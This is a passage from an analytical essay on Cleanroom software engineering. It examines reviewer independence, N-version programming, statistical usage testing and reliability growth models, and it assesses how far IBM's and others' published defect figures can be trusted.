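Compilation then exposed 74 faults and testing another 175 in about 31 KSLOC, or 8 per KSLOC. The estimate of 13 therefore looks too high, unless testing missed another 5 per KSLOC. But the overlap between the readers describes only a single round of reading, while the 30 faults per KSLOC are the total from all rounds. Most modules went through two or three rounds, with the module's author making corrections in between, so a reader in the second round could no longer find a fault that the other had reported in the first. If each reader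 had read everything afresh in every round, with a 44 percent chance of finding each remaining fault, they should have left far fewer.

| Complete rounds of reading | Share of faults that both readers miss | Faults left per KSLOC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 13 |
| 2 | 10% | 3 |
| 3 | 3% | 1 |

The rate of 8 faults per KSLOC is much higher than the 1 to 3 expected after two or three rounds. Even without the compilation faults, which were mostly typing slips, it is 5.6. A likely reason is that some faults were hard for everyone to find, so the readers kept missing the same ones. Readers may also have looked mainly at the corrected lines in later rounds, in which case the estimate for one round is more accurate. Some of the 175 faults may have been introduced after the reading, when developers changed the code in response to failed tests and new specifications.

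Nobody knows how many faults were left after testing. A fault that neither reader could see doesn't affect the overlap between their findings, so the true number could be well above any of these estimates.

A team trained in functional verification may do better than Goddard's readers, who were not using it. The Software Technology Support Center pamphlet describes an IBM team that tried both unit testing and team verification on one module of its tape drive software. Unit testing took one and a half person-weeks and found seven errors. Verification took an hour and a half and found the same seven and three more. Ten errors in one module is weak evidence, though, and if the same developers did both, they may have known what to look for the second time.

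### Programs that fail together

Stronger evidence about independence comes from programmers. In N-version programming, several people separately write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system takes the majority answer. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in a thousand. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in a million.

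Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) by running 27 such programs, written independently by programmers at two universities, on a million test cases. Each program was extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) also reports this result. One plausible explanation is that some inputs are harder to handle, like the hard conditions in the five-reviewer example.

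Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that they had tested only the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Extra versions may therefore still be useful, but nobody can calculate their combined reliability just by multiplying their individual failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that the subject is topical again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

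Cleanroom reviewers have one advantage over these programs because their decision must be unanimous. An error gets through only if every reviewer misses it, while a majority vote among three programs goes wrong if two of them give the same wrong answer. The programmers worked separately, though, but Cleanroom reviewers usually share their training and the author's explanation.

### Answering aloud and answering alone

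Answering aloud makes reviewers less independent, because whoever speaks second has already heard one yes. Linger wanted each member to verify every condition individually, but nobody can tell whether a yes comes from checking the condition or from trusting the author. If five reviewers working independently would each wrongly accept a false condition 10 percent of the time, the chance that all five accept it is 1 in 100,000. If each of the last four instead repeats the first answer half of the time, that chance rises to about 1 in 110.

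Saying no is also socially uncomfortable, since it holds up the meeting and may send a colleague's work back. On AOEXPERT/MVS the whole team took responsibility for correctness, which makes criticism less personal but may tempt a tired member to rely on the others.

But giving up the meeting altogether would be a mistake, because people who have to explain a step aloud sometimes discover that they can't. Linger and Trammell noted that peer review uncovers differing interpretations of the requirements, which people reading alone might never notice.

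A team can keep the meeting but have reviewers answer privately first. Reviewers could get the material two days early, mark each condition yes, no or unsure, and send their marks to the moderator. The meeting would then start with the conditions that anyone doubted. Porter and Votta studied requirements inspections that worked roughly this way, with reviewers searching alone before pooling the faults they found at a meeting. Private marks would also let a team calculate how much its reviewers' answers overlapped and get a rough lower estimate of what they had missed before testing began. Linger and Trammell measure a review by the percentage of all defects it found, which is available only after testing.

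Reviewers can also check the conditions in different orders. One person could start with the top-level design and another with the smallest loops, so they would get tired in different places. Porter and Votta went further and proposed that each reviewer use a different technique to search for a different class of faults. In a Cleanroom team, one member might concentrate on the boundaries of loops and another on changes to variables that the intended function doesn't mention. Everyone would still have to answer every condition, because otherwise only one person would be looking for each kind of fault.

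If the argument for a critical part is written down, someone outside the team can check it without hearing the author's explanation. Writing it takes time and isn't worth it for most code. The best reader is probably someone from another project who knows the outside code well, because that person is less likely to share the team's misunderstandings.

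## Testing by samples of expected use

Cleanroom teams still test because reviewers miss faults, as the readers at Goddard did, and because customers want to know how often the program will fail. Reviewers can't work that out by reading code. In Linger's view, testers can't put quality into software, so their job is to measure it.

The number of errors found in ordinary testing is a poor measure of a program's quality, because a high count may mean bad code or thorough testing. But if testers draw their cases at random from expected use, they can estimate what share of users' runs will fail, much as a pollster estimates a vote from a sample of voters. The randomness comes from the users, who do different things with the program. This kind of measurement was part of the plan from the beginning. Mills's unpublished January 1980 report, *A Certified MTBF for Clean Room Software Development*,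 already had mean time between failures (MTBF) in its title.

### From expected use to test cases

The certification team lists what users can do, including mistakes they can make, and estimates how often they do each thing. To make these estimates, it can ask future users or study how people used an earlier version. It then draws test cases at random in those proportions, runs them, checks the results, and records how long the program ran before each failure.

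Linger's example is a program with four commands. The team divides the numbers from 0 to 99 among them in proportion to their use.

| Command | Share of use | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Update | 32% | 0–31 |
| Delete | 14% | 32–45 |
| Query | 46% | 46–91 |
| Print | 8% | 92–99 |

Six random numbers make one test. For instance, the numbers 29, 11, 47, 52, 26 and 94 give update, update, query, query, update, print. A computer can produce thousands of such tests. About 61 percent of them (0.92 to the sixth power) will contain no print command, which the team accepts because users rarely print.

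Real users don't choose each command independently. Someone who has just deleted a record may well query the file to check that it's gone. Teams can represent these dependencies with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends on the current state. Building an accurate model can take a lot of work. Mills gave the example of a compiler, which accepts only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. Testers would learn little by feeding it random characters, so they need a model that produces valid programs and texts that are almost valid programs.

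Someone also has to know the correct result of every test. The testers at Goddard usually found working out these results slow and tedious, which matters a great deal if a team needs thousands of them.

### How many tests must pass

Suppose a program fails in a share p of its uses. A random test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants a program this bad to have only a small chance of passing them all, at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. Solving for n gives

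    n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the team rounds n up. Poore, Mills and Mutchler (1993), in *Planning and Certifying Software*, used this rule to calculate the first three rows below, and the last row extends it.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
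| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent takes about 50 percent more tests, while showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

Here, 95 percent confidence means that a program failing more than once in 1,000 uses would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 2,995 tests. Poore and colleagues warned that it does not mean the claim of reliability has a 95 percent chance of being true. For example, if a company submitted only bad programs, every certificate it earned would be false.

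Good programs can also fail certification. Suppose the goal is an average of 100 uses between failures, and the program averages 500. Certifying the goal at 90 percent confidence requires passing all 230 tests, and the program has more than a one-in-three chance of failing at least one. If the team runs 531 tests and allows up to two failures, Poore and colleagues put the chance of rejection below 10 percent. But the team may then certify a program with known errors. If the developers correct them, the certificate no longer applies.

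### Estimating reliability while the program changes

Testers usually do find failures, and developers correct the program after each one, so no single version gets much testing. Currit, Dyer and Mills (1986), in *Certifying the reliability of software*, described a model for projecting reliability in this situation. Mills and colleagues gave it as

    MTTF = M × Rᶜ

where M is the mean time to failure before any corrections, c is the number of changes made so far, and R is the factor by which each change multiplies the mean time to failure. If a program starts at 2 hours and R is 1.5, then after ten changes its estimated MTTF is 2 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 115 hours. If R is below 1, the changes are making the program worse.

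The team estimates M and R from the times between failures. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line, ln MTTF = ln M + c ln R, which the team fits to the logarithms of the observed times. Suppose the original program runs for 3 hours before failing, the next version for 2 hours and the one after that for 12. The best-fitting line gives M as about 2.1 and R as 2, so the estimate after a third change is 2.1 × 2³, or about 17 hours. (This example leaves out the correction for bias that Poore and colleagues add.) If the last run had lasted 27 hours instead of 12, R would be 3 and the estimate would be 49 hours. That could happen by luck, since under the model's assumptions a version that averages 12 hours has about a one-in-ten chance of running for at least 27.

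These estimates also describe a version nobody has tested yet. They assume the next change will help as much as earlier ones did, although, as Mills stressed, some fixes introduce new faults. Mills and colleagues accepted that nobody could know whether M and R were right, and called the formula a "contractual basis" for certification. The supplier and the customer agree on the calculation beforehand, much as accountants use an agreed method to certify a bank's net worth. The agreed calculation can settle whether the supplier has met the contract, but both parties may still be wrong about how often the program will fail.

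Poore and colleagues calculated how much the model adds to the evidence. The predicted MTTF, measured in uses, is roughly R − 1 times the number of tests, so with an R of 3, 1,000 tests lead to a prediction of about 2,000 uses between failures. If 1,000 tests of one unchanged version all passed, they would support a claim of only about 430 uses at 90 percent confidence. The model's figure is higher entirely because it assumes steady improvement.

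*Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) lists a 12,000-line research project whose team certified its reliability as 0.9978, or one failure in about 455 uses. The team ran 989 test cases and found 36 failures. Even if all 989 had passed on a single version, they would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, a rate of at most one failure in about 330 uses. The certified figure therefore presumably relied on a reliability growth model.

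The formula is also based on observed failures, so it has less data when the reviews have gone well. By 1993 Mills preferred to certify a program on an unbroken run of successful tests and to continue the count after release.

### Adams's data on IBM errors

The case for sampling common uses draws heavily on Adams's data about errors in nine major IBM products. Cobb and Mills averaged the data as follows.

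| Average use before the error causes a failure | Share of errors | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

Correcting every error in the top two rows would remove 61.6 percent of the errors but prevent only 2.9 percent of the failures. The errors in the bottom two rows, 1.4 percent of the total, cause 53.7 percent of the failures. The pattern was similar in all nine products.

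Mills concluded that testers should look for the errors users meet most often, and that sampling expected use finds these far better than coverage testing, in which testers choose cases that exercise every part of the code. Mills calculated that the next correction found by usage testing would increase the mean time to failure about 30 times as much as the next one found by coverage testing. Cobb and Mills had earlier put the factor at 21, and Linger wrote "more than 20 times". The figure of 21 is wrong because Cobb and Mills added up the expected gains from usage testing but didn't divide by the corresponding sum for coverage testing, so their result depends on the unit of time they used, thousands of months. With the division, their data also give about 30.

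But this factor comes from a calculation, not a trial of the two methods. It assumes that coverage testing is equally likely to find any error, however often that error causes failures. In practice, an error that a typical user meets every year or two is probably easier for any tester to trigger than a rarer one. The factor also applies only to the next correction, and the advantage shrinks as the common errors disappear. Adams studied products that IBM had already tested and released, so the data can't show how well unit tests work on new code. Starting with common uses is still sensible for testers with limited time, even if the true advantage is much smaller than 30.

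Rare errors matter more when a product has many users. An error that causes one failure in 5,000 years of use will appear about twice a year if 10,000 customers run the program all the time.

### Beizer's objection to the ban on unit tests

Cobb and Mills confirmed that they meant nobody should run unit tests. In *Cleanroom process model*, a critique published in *IEEE Software*, Beizer (1997) agreed with many Cleanroom practices but objected to its attack on every kind of testing except random sampling. He thought the attack on unit testing was especially harmful and said it had "promoted dangerous malpractice". *Counterclaims*, a University of Washington lecture slide on the article, adds the questions of whether comparisons with other methods were fair and why anyone should trust reliability models so much when expected use is so hard to describe well.

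Mills's main argument for the ban was that private debugging introduces new faults. Cobb and Mills added that unit tests are expensive to prepare and that a logical argument is a better way to show that a unit meets its specification. These are good reasons not to let private debugging replace the review, but they don't rule out unit tests after the review. The independent testers could run them once the team had approved the code, record every failure, and send each correction back for review. The team would still count errors from first execution, and the random tests would still measure reliability.

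Such tests would be useful where reviewers are weak. They could show what a vendor's function does, or try the value at which a loop should stop. If users reach that value once in a million runs, a few thousand random tests will almost certainly miss it. Beizer seems right to oppose the ban, since the case for random sampling doesn't require it.

Beizer also pointed out that Cleanroom had not entered the mainstream after years of advocacy, whereas formal inspections and coverage tools had. This is weaker evidence against Cleanroom, because companies may avoid an effective method if it takes a lot of training.

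### Rare emergencies, different users and attackers

If users need a program's emergency shutdown once in 100,000 runs, a sample of 4,603 random tests has less than a 5 percent chance of including it. Linger proposes certifying such functions separately, with their own model of use, and gives the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor as an example. If the shutdown passes 4,603 tests drawn from realistic emergencies, the team can claim with 99 percent confidence that it fails in fewer than one emergency in 1,000. That would mean fewer than one failed shutdown in 100 million runs. Mills also wanted teams to group tests by importance, possibly into hundreds or thousands of groups, and to run some critical cases every time.

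This deals with the dangers the team has thought of. The team must also know what real emergencies look like, and there may be few records of them to learn from.

Poore and colleagues noted that a higher confidence level reduces sampling error but not errors in the model of ordinary use. Suppose Linger's four-command program fails once in every 100 print commands and never on other commands. If printing makes up 8 percent of use, one command in 1,250 fails. In an office where printing makes up 40 percent, one in 250 fails. A certified rate of fewer than one failure in 1,000 commands would be correct for the original users but wrong for this office. The team can reduce the problem by keeping separate results for each command and recalculating the failure rate for each new mix, but this misses failures that depend on the order of commands.

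A failure rate measured under normal use doesn't predict how often a program will fail under attack, because an attacker who finds an input that crashes it can send that input every time, however rare it is in normal use. Testers can add known kinds of attack to their cases and may find faults that way, but they can't use the results to estimate a failure rate, because attackers look for inputs the testers left out. The correctness review is more useful here because its conditions cover every permitted input, regardless of how often it occurs. For this, the specification must define what the program does with hostile inputs as well as ordinary ones.

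### Failure rates too low to measure

Some software must fail so rarely that nobody can test it long enough to measure its failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Its mean time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

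Testing faster than real time helps when inputs arrive slowly. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. But flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing at a tenth of a second per input saves no time.

Butler and Finelli also checked whether growth models like M × Rᶜ could avoid the problem. They used data from an experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan removed faults from six programs one at a time. In one program, each correction cut the failure rate to about a quarter, so R was about 4. If this continued, 23 corrections would reach the goal, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

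Sampling is still useful for an office program, where one failure in 1,000 uses may be acceptable and running 4,603 tests is practical. For flight controls, sampling can expose software that fails often, but it can't show that the software meets the required failure rate. Engineers have to rely on other evidence for that, such as a correctness argument, but nobody has shown that human reviewers make mistakes that rarely either. Counting successful use after release, as Mills suggested, would provide many more hours of evidence, but passengers would bear the risk while it was being collected.

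### What NASA and IBM did in practice

On NASA's first Cleanroom project, the testers built their model of use from their own experience and from watching people operate similar systems. The test cases it generated hardly varied because, according to Green and colleagues, operators had few options, the program ran through its steps in order, and much of its input came from other systems. The testers dropped many of the cases because time was short and those cases would have revealed little more about the system. They changed others when test data or parts of the program weren't ready, and added some of their own for critical functions that operators rarely use.

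These were reasonable decisions, but testers who drop and alter cases no longer have a random sample, so they can't use the formulas for confidence and failure rates. The lack of variety also suggests that the testers modeled the wrong thing. If the program's behavior depended mainly on incoming data, they might have learned more by sampling the data than the operators' choices.

IBM used the technique on only part of Redwing, the internal name for the AOEXPERT/MVS project. Hausler (1992), in *A Recent Cleanroom Success Story*, reported that the managers agreed it would be very effective but doubted that the testers could learn it in time for the first increment. They were most worried about describing expected use. The testers used it for the workstation component, which provided the user interface and made up about 40 percent of the code. Hausler's list of what to do differently next time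 included "Conduct statistical testing."

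## How far IBM's defect figures can be trusted

IBM's published results for Cleanroom were mostly defect densities, not failure rates. In 1993 Linger tabulated projects totaling more than half a million lines of code. Testers had found between 0 and 5.1 errors per KLOC, with an average of 3.3. For ordinary software, Linger gave 30 to 50 errors per KLOC at the start of unit testing. If that comparison is fair, Cleanroom code had about a tenth of the usual number of defects when it first ran.

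### The main industrial projects

The table covers four IBM projects and one at the Swedish telephone company Ericsson. All the counts start when testers first ran the code.

| Project | Code | Team | Defects found in testing | Per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter flight program | 33 KLOC | not reported | 79 corrections | 2.3 |
| COBOL Structuring Facility | 52 KLOC new, 85 in all | 6 | 179 corrections | 3.4 |
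| Redwing (AOEXPERT/MVS) | 107 KLOC | about 50 | 274 defects | 2.6 |
| Device controller | 40 KLOC | 5 | about 72 errors | 1.8 |
| Ericsson OS32 operating system | 350 or 374 KLOC | 73 | about 350 errors or fewer | 1 or less |

Linger gave only a defect density for the device controller, so the figure of 72 defects is that density multiplied by the size of the code. The Ericsson count is a similar estimate. Hausler, Linger and Trammell's article, reprinted by the Software Technology Support Center, gives the size of the Ericsson system as 350 KLOC and says it was still being completed. Linger's overview in the same pamphlet gives 374 KLOC.

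The average of 3.3 errors per KLOC includes projects from outside IBM. NASA's projects supplied about 210 of the 550 KLOC and roughly half of the errors, and the other projects average about 2.7. A year later, Hausler, Linger and Trammell gave an average of 2.3 over close to a million lines. Most of the drop came from adding Ericsson's data, without which the new average is about 3.2.

Defect density also depends on which lines people count. The device controller's 40 KLOC included its function definitions, which were probably intended functions written as comments. If so, only 9,500 lines could contain a coding error, and the density for those lines was about 7.6 per KLOC. That is still low for code nobody had run, but it is four times the published figure.

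The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Cobb and Mills reported 1.7 errors per KLOC for their 12,000-line research project because they counted only the 20 logic errors. The testers had found 36 failures, or 3.0 per KLOC, which is the figure Linger listed for what appears to be the same program.

### Counting from first execution

Linger was right to insist that error counts for Cleanroom and ordinary projects start at the same event. Otherwise, an ordinary project that reports 5 errors per KLOC after unit testing would seem nearly as good as a Cleanroom project with 3.3, even though the ordinary project's count leaves out the errors found during unit testing.

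But counting defects only from first execution can also make Cleanroom look better than it is. Ordinary programmers run their code before they consider it finished, because that is a quick way to find mistakes. Cleanroom developers find many of the same mistakes before running the code, so those mistakes aren't counted. The comparison is therefore between a program that a whole team has reviewed and another programmer's first draft.

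One could instead compare the two programs when their developers finish their own work and hand over to the testers. Linger's example would then give 5 errors against 3.3, a reduction of only a third, though the 5 was an illustration and not a measurement. Cobb and Mills said that unit testing leaves 10 to 30 fixes per KLOC for later phases, while functional verification leaves 2 to 5. Those figures imply an advantage of between 2 and 15 times. Cleanroom does better on either comparison, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

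The figures for ordinary code at first execution vary too. Hausler used 30 errors per KLOC for Redwing, and the 1994 article gave 25 to 35 or more. Mills and colleagues gave industry averages of 50 to 60, but these seem to be totals that include defects found by reading. They also said that ordinary teams usually find 60 percent of defects before first execution, which would leave 20 to 24 per KLOC. Cleanroom's average of 3.3 is six times better than a baseline of 20 and 15 times better than a baseline of 50.

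None of these baselines came from a control group. IBM didn't have a second team build the helicopter program or Redwing in the ordinary way. An industry average mixes easy and hard programs in different languages, and companies have different rules for what counts as a line or an error. Hausler compared Redwing's 274 defects with 3,210 "projected" ones, a figure he got by multiplying 107 KLOC by 30 defects per KLOC. The Redwing testers had made a more useful forecast from earlier Cleanroom projects, of 4 defects per KLOC in increment testing and 1 in system testing, or 535 in total. Redwing therefore had about half the defects that people who knew the method had expected.

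First execution is also a less exact starting point for counting defects than it sounds. For an IBM image component of 3,500 lines, the 1994 table lists five syntax errors at the first compilation separately from the three errors found in testing. Hausler, Linger and Trammell also said that a ban on unit testing did not mean "no use of the machine". Developers could run experiments to evaluate an algorithm or find out how someone else's software behaved. Such experiments are sensible because reviewers are weak at checking outside code, but a developer who tries out an algorithm first may remove defects before the count begins.

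### Defects that nobody looked for

The number of defects found in testing depends on how thoroughly the testers looked. A few thousand runs sampled from expected use would miss nearly all of the rare errors that made up most of Adams's data. Programmers who test each unit and exercise every branch may find some of those errors and count them. So part of the gap between 3 and 30 errors per KLOC could come from Cleanroom testers ignoring rare defects, as the method requires. This doubt applies less to Redwing, whose testers sampled expected use for only part of the product and also ran system, performance and field tests.

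Some of the zero-error results come from little testing. An IBM team wrote 600 lines of system software that passed 130 random tests without an error. With 90 percent confidence, this rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 57. Even at Linger's average of 3.3 errors per KLOC, a program of that size would have about a 1 in 7 chance of containing no detectable error. A Martin Marietta program of 1,820 lines also had no errors, which is harder to attribute to luck because the same calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 400.

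The software for IBM's 3490E tape drive shows how untested code can lower an error density. It had 86 KLOC, developed in three increments, and 1.2 errors per KLOC. (The device controller in the table was probably an earlier stage of this software, since the descriptions of the team and hardware match.) To meet an urgent deadline, the developers sent the third increment, untested, to the team that combined hardware and software. That team tried it with live data and found no errors. But if the 86 KLOC include the third increment, it lowered the density without going through the usual tests.

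Another calculation made an Army project look as if it kept improving. Sherer, Arnold and Kouchakdjian described how a team at Picatinny Arsenal rewrote the software soldiers use to aim mortars. For each increment, they divided the new failures by all the code written so far. The last column below uses only the new code as the divisor.

| Increment | New lines | Failures | Published failures per KLOC | Failures per KLOC of new code |
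|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,500 | 24 | 2.82 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 13,563 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 6,516 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 9,576 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.6 |

The published failure rate falls partly because the amount of code it is divided by keeps growing. Results did improve after the first increment, but most of the improvement came from better communication. Of the first 24 failures, 19 arose because nobody had told the testers about approved design changes. Coding errors rose from 2 in the first increment to 3, 3 and 6 in the next three. The overall rate of 1.1 failures per KLOC is still very good, and the authors called their results preliminary.

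Customer data would help, but there is little of it. Users of the COBOL Structuring Facility reported seven minor errors in the first three years. Linger's overview mentions a device controller that ran for two years at over 300 customer sites with no errors. That is an excellent result for the customers, but weaker evidence of how many defects remained. If each site used the controller continuously, the total was about 600 years of use. A defect that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of use, on average, would have only an 11 percent chance of appearing in that time. Redwing had not reached the market when Hausler reported on it, although three trial sites had found no operational errors.

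### Who reported the figures

Nearly everyone who published these results had a stake in the method. Linger worked at IBM's Cleanroom Software Technology Center, which taught Cleanroom to other teams and advised them on it. Hausler was the center's customer contact. Cobb and Mills were at Software Engineering Technology, a company that sold Cleanroom training and handbooks and helped coach the Army team. Sommerville (2008), in *Cleanroom experience*, observed that reports of industrial success came mostly from the method's developers.

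The fact that Cleanroom's promoters supplied these figures doesn't mean they invented them, since people who promote a method are often the only ones who keep records on it. Linger also published enough detail for others to check the arithmetic. The larger problem is that outsiders don't know which projects were left out. Cobb and Mills headed their table a "selected sample" and added that all other projects they knew of had also reported substantial improvements, but a team that gave up on Cleanroom after two months would probably have had no defect density to report.

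There is some evidence against deliberate selection. Linger's 1993 table includes the printer application, with 5.1 errors per KLOC, and the 1994 version added a University of Tennessee tool with 6.1, the worst result of all. Omitting both would have made the figures look better.

Five of the IBM entries in 1993 covered only a first increment, of 600 to 21,900 lines. The 1994 table still listed the same five by their first increments, including two from 1991. What happened to the later increments is unknown, and early figures sometimes got worse. The database transaction processor went from 1.8 errors per KLOC in 8,500 lines to 2.4 in 21,500. Testers found 53 errors in the first 20,000 lines of the COBOL Structuring Facility, or about 2.7 per KLOC, but the later version had 3.4. Redwing's three increments had 2.7, 0.8 and 2.4 errors per KLOC, so first increments aren't always the cleanest,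 but they are too small a part of most systems to represent the whole.

### Projects that used only part of the method

Cobb and Mills included software for the space shuttle and for IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter among their Cleanroom projects. The typewriter had been used by millions of people over more than six years, with no reported software failure. By their own table, though, both teams used functional verification and inspections, not the full Cleanroom method. These are good results for careful reading, but we can't tell from them whether banning unit tests helped, because the teams may well have run them.

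Redwing's managers called their version an "introductory implementation", with incomplete statistical testing and a specification that was informal at first. Hausler, Linger and Trammell wrote that partial use had brought substantial gains, apparently referring to Ericsson as well as Redwing. If so, almost half of the code in the 1994 table came from two projects that did not follow the whole method.

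A team may get much of Cleanroom's benefit without learning all of it, which is encouraging for managers but makes the low defect numbers harder to explain. Redwing's developers worked in increments, wrote intended functions, reviewed every design in teams and left first execution to other people. Any of these practices could have reduced the defects. People may also count partial use as Cleanroom when it succeeds and blame the missing parts when it fails.

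### Staff, specifications and working time

The teams may have been better than average. Many of IBM's teams had only four to seven people, and they could ask the method's inventors for advice. Sommerville thought Cleanroom worked for skilled and committed engineers, but that nobody knew whether it would work in organisations with fewer of them.

Ordinary programmers could evidently learn Cleanroom, but they had more expert help than most teams can expect. Green and colleagues wrote that the developers of the COBOL Structuring Facility came straight from college. Their inexperience may have made them easier to train, because they had no working habits to give up. Redwing's staff ranged from people retraining as programmers to some with 25 years' experience, and few of them knew the mainframe system they were writing for. Three people with earlier Cleanroom experience coached the rest, and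 most developers needed a full increment to become proficient. The Army team had about 16 staff-months of training and coaching alongside 86 of project work.

Redwing also spent 15 months on requirements with half a dozen customers before development began. A team using ordinary methods would probably have made fewer mistakes too if it had spent that long on requirements.

Hausler's productivity figure for Redwing, 486 lines per person-month, counts only developers' time from design specification to the end of increment testing. It excludes testers' time. Linger's figure for the COBOL Structuring Facility, 740 lines per person-month, includes specification, testing, user manuals and management, so readers can't use the two figures to judge which team worked faster.

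Hausler reported that Redwing's productivity was 36 percent higher than planned. But the program was also 49 percent longer than planned, at 107 KLOC instead of 72, partly because the developers didn't know the windowing system well. Writing 72 KLOC at the planned average of 358 lines a month would have taken about 201 person-months, and the actual work took about 220. The product therefore took about a tenth more developer time than the plan implied, while the productivity figure alone would suggest a quarter less. This was still respectable, since the requirements grew too, and the team kept to its schedule. The extra code also lowered the defect density, because 274 defects are 2.6 per KLOC in 107 KLOC but would have been 3.8 in 72.

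The Army team reported three to four times the local productivity, but its baseline was even weaker. The comparison projects were mostly corrections and additions to old Fortran and assembler programs, while the Cleanroom team was rewriting a system in Ada. Fixing a line in an old program can take days of reading, so maintenance projects will produce few lines per month whatever method people use.

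### Two accounts of the COBOL Structuring Facility

The COBOL Structuring Facility would be the best test of formal verification in industry if its developers used verification throughout. Mills and colleagues said the developers did, but Green and colleagues said the developers used walkthroughs instead.

In *A case study in cleanroom software engineering*, Linger and Mills (1988) wrote that mathematical verification replaced unit debugging, and they listed functional verification among the methods they described. This agrees with the 1987 article, but Linger and Mills were two of its three authors, so it isn't independent support. Green and colleagues were describing somebody else's project in a short historical passage, but they had advice from Michael Dyer, the third author of the 1987 article, and from another IBM manager, F. Terry Baker, so they may have heard about the walkthroughs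 from people who knew the project.

The two accounts may describe the same meetings. Green and colleagues added that the meetings emphasized proving the design correct instead of finding errors, as a Cleanroom review is supposed to. A team that talked through each branch and loop and agreed it was right could call this a verification or a walkthrough, depending on how strictly it asked the questions. Practice may also have changed between the first 20,000 lines, which Mills and colleagues described in 1987, and the later versions.

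Neither interpretation gives a reason to doubt the 179 corrections, but the cause of the low defect count remains uncertain. The project is good evidence that a small team can produce a complicated program with few defects by keeping its design simple and reading it together before anyone runs it. It is much weaker evidence that the team needed to check the correctness conditions one by one.

### Verified and debugged code in one product

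The most useful comparison comes from an early project, described by Mills and colleagues, in which developers verified some parts of a product and debugged others. The verified parts provided about half of the product's functions but had a quarter of the errors and caused less than 10 percent of the severe failures. Correcting an error in them took about a fifth of the usual time. The project was probably the helicopter program, since later tables list the same fivefold reduction in the effort of fixing errors for that program.

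If the two halves had similar amounts of code, the debugged half had three times as many errors per line and at least nine times as many severe failures. Both halves belonged to one product, so differences between companies or types of software can't explain the gap. If the programmers of the debugged half removed some errors privately before the count began, the true difference was larger.

It was not an experiment, though. Mills and colleagues didn't explain how the managers divided the work, and the managers may have given the verification team the clearer parts or the better programmers. Half of the functions may not have been half of the code. But a threefold reduction is more believable than the tenfold one that comes from comparing Cleanroom with industry averages, and it would still be a large improvement.

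The types of error also support the method. Testers found 63 errors in the 17,800 lines of a prototype for air traffic control, but only two were severe and only five required a design change. If Cleanroom's low counts came only from weak testing, we would expect some serious design errors to turn up later. Where customers have reported back, they mention very few errors of any kind.

Ericsson's managers said that finding an error took less than one person-hour on average in team reviews and 17.5 in testing. Reviews find the easy errors first, so finding one more error that way might have taken much more than an hour. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that the team was right to set aside two days a week for preparing and holding reviews.

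### Why Cleanroom faded

By the mid-1990s, supporters were asking why so few companies had adopted a method with such good results. Johnnie Henderson, a consultant at Loral Space Information Systems, gave three reasons in the Software Technology Support Center pamphlet. People thought Cleanroom was too theoretical, mathematical and radical for real projects. It told programmers not to run unit tests, the opposite of what most of them did. And it required everyone to follow a defined process, while most of the industry still worked informally. Henderson hoped Cleanroom was just slow to spread, because one estimate said basic innovations usually took 30 years to be adopted.

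Jones later explained the method's limited use in *Cleanroom Software Engineering (CSE)* in almost the same words as Henderson's first reason, so the two explanations may not be independent. Beizer, who objected to the ban on unit tests, also complained in 1997 that almost nothing critical of Cleanroom had appeared in print, and wondered whether the best potential critics had not taken it seriously. If so, the favorable figures went largely unchallenged for a decade. A University of Washington slide from the same period summarized Beizer's warning that Cleanroom would not spread widely unless it accepted modern testing methods.

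Sommerville wrote in 2008 that there had been considerable interest in Cleanroom in the late 1990s but no recent reports of its use. By then, running a small test had become quick and cheap, which made Cleanroom's ban on such tests harder to defend. Cleanroom also requires a lot of preparation. All of Redwing's staff, including managers, had to take a three-day class, and the company had to change its planning procedures, before anyone could know whether the method would be worthwhile.

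Cleanroom's decline casts more doubt on the claims about productivity than on those about defects. Supporters reported that Cleanroom teams worked 1.5 to 5 times as fast as others. A company that saw its programmers work five times as fast would have had a strong reason to continue, even if they disliked the mathematics. A reduction in defects gives a company less incentive to continue, because the savings come later and often go to another department or to the customer.

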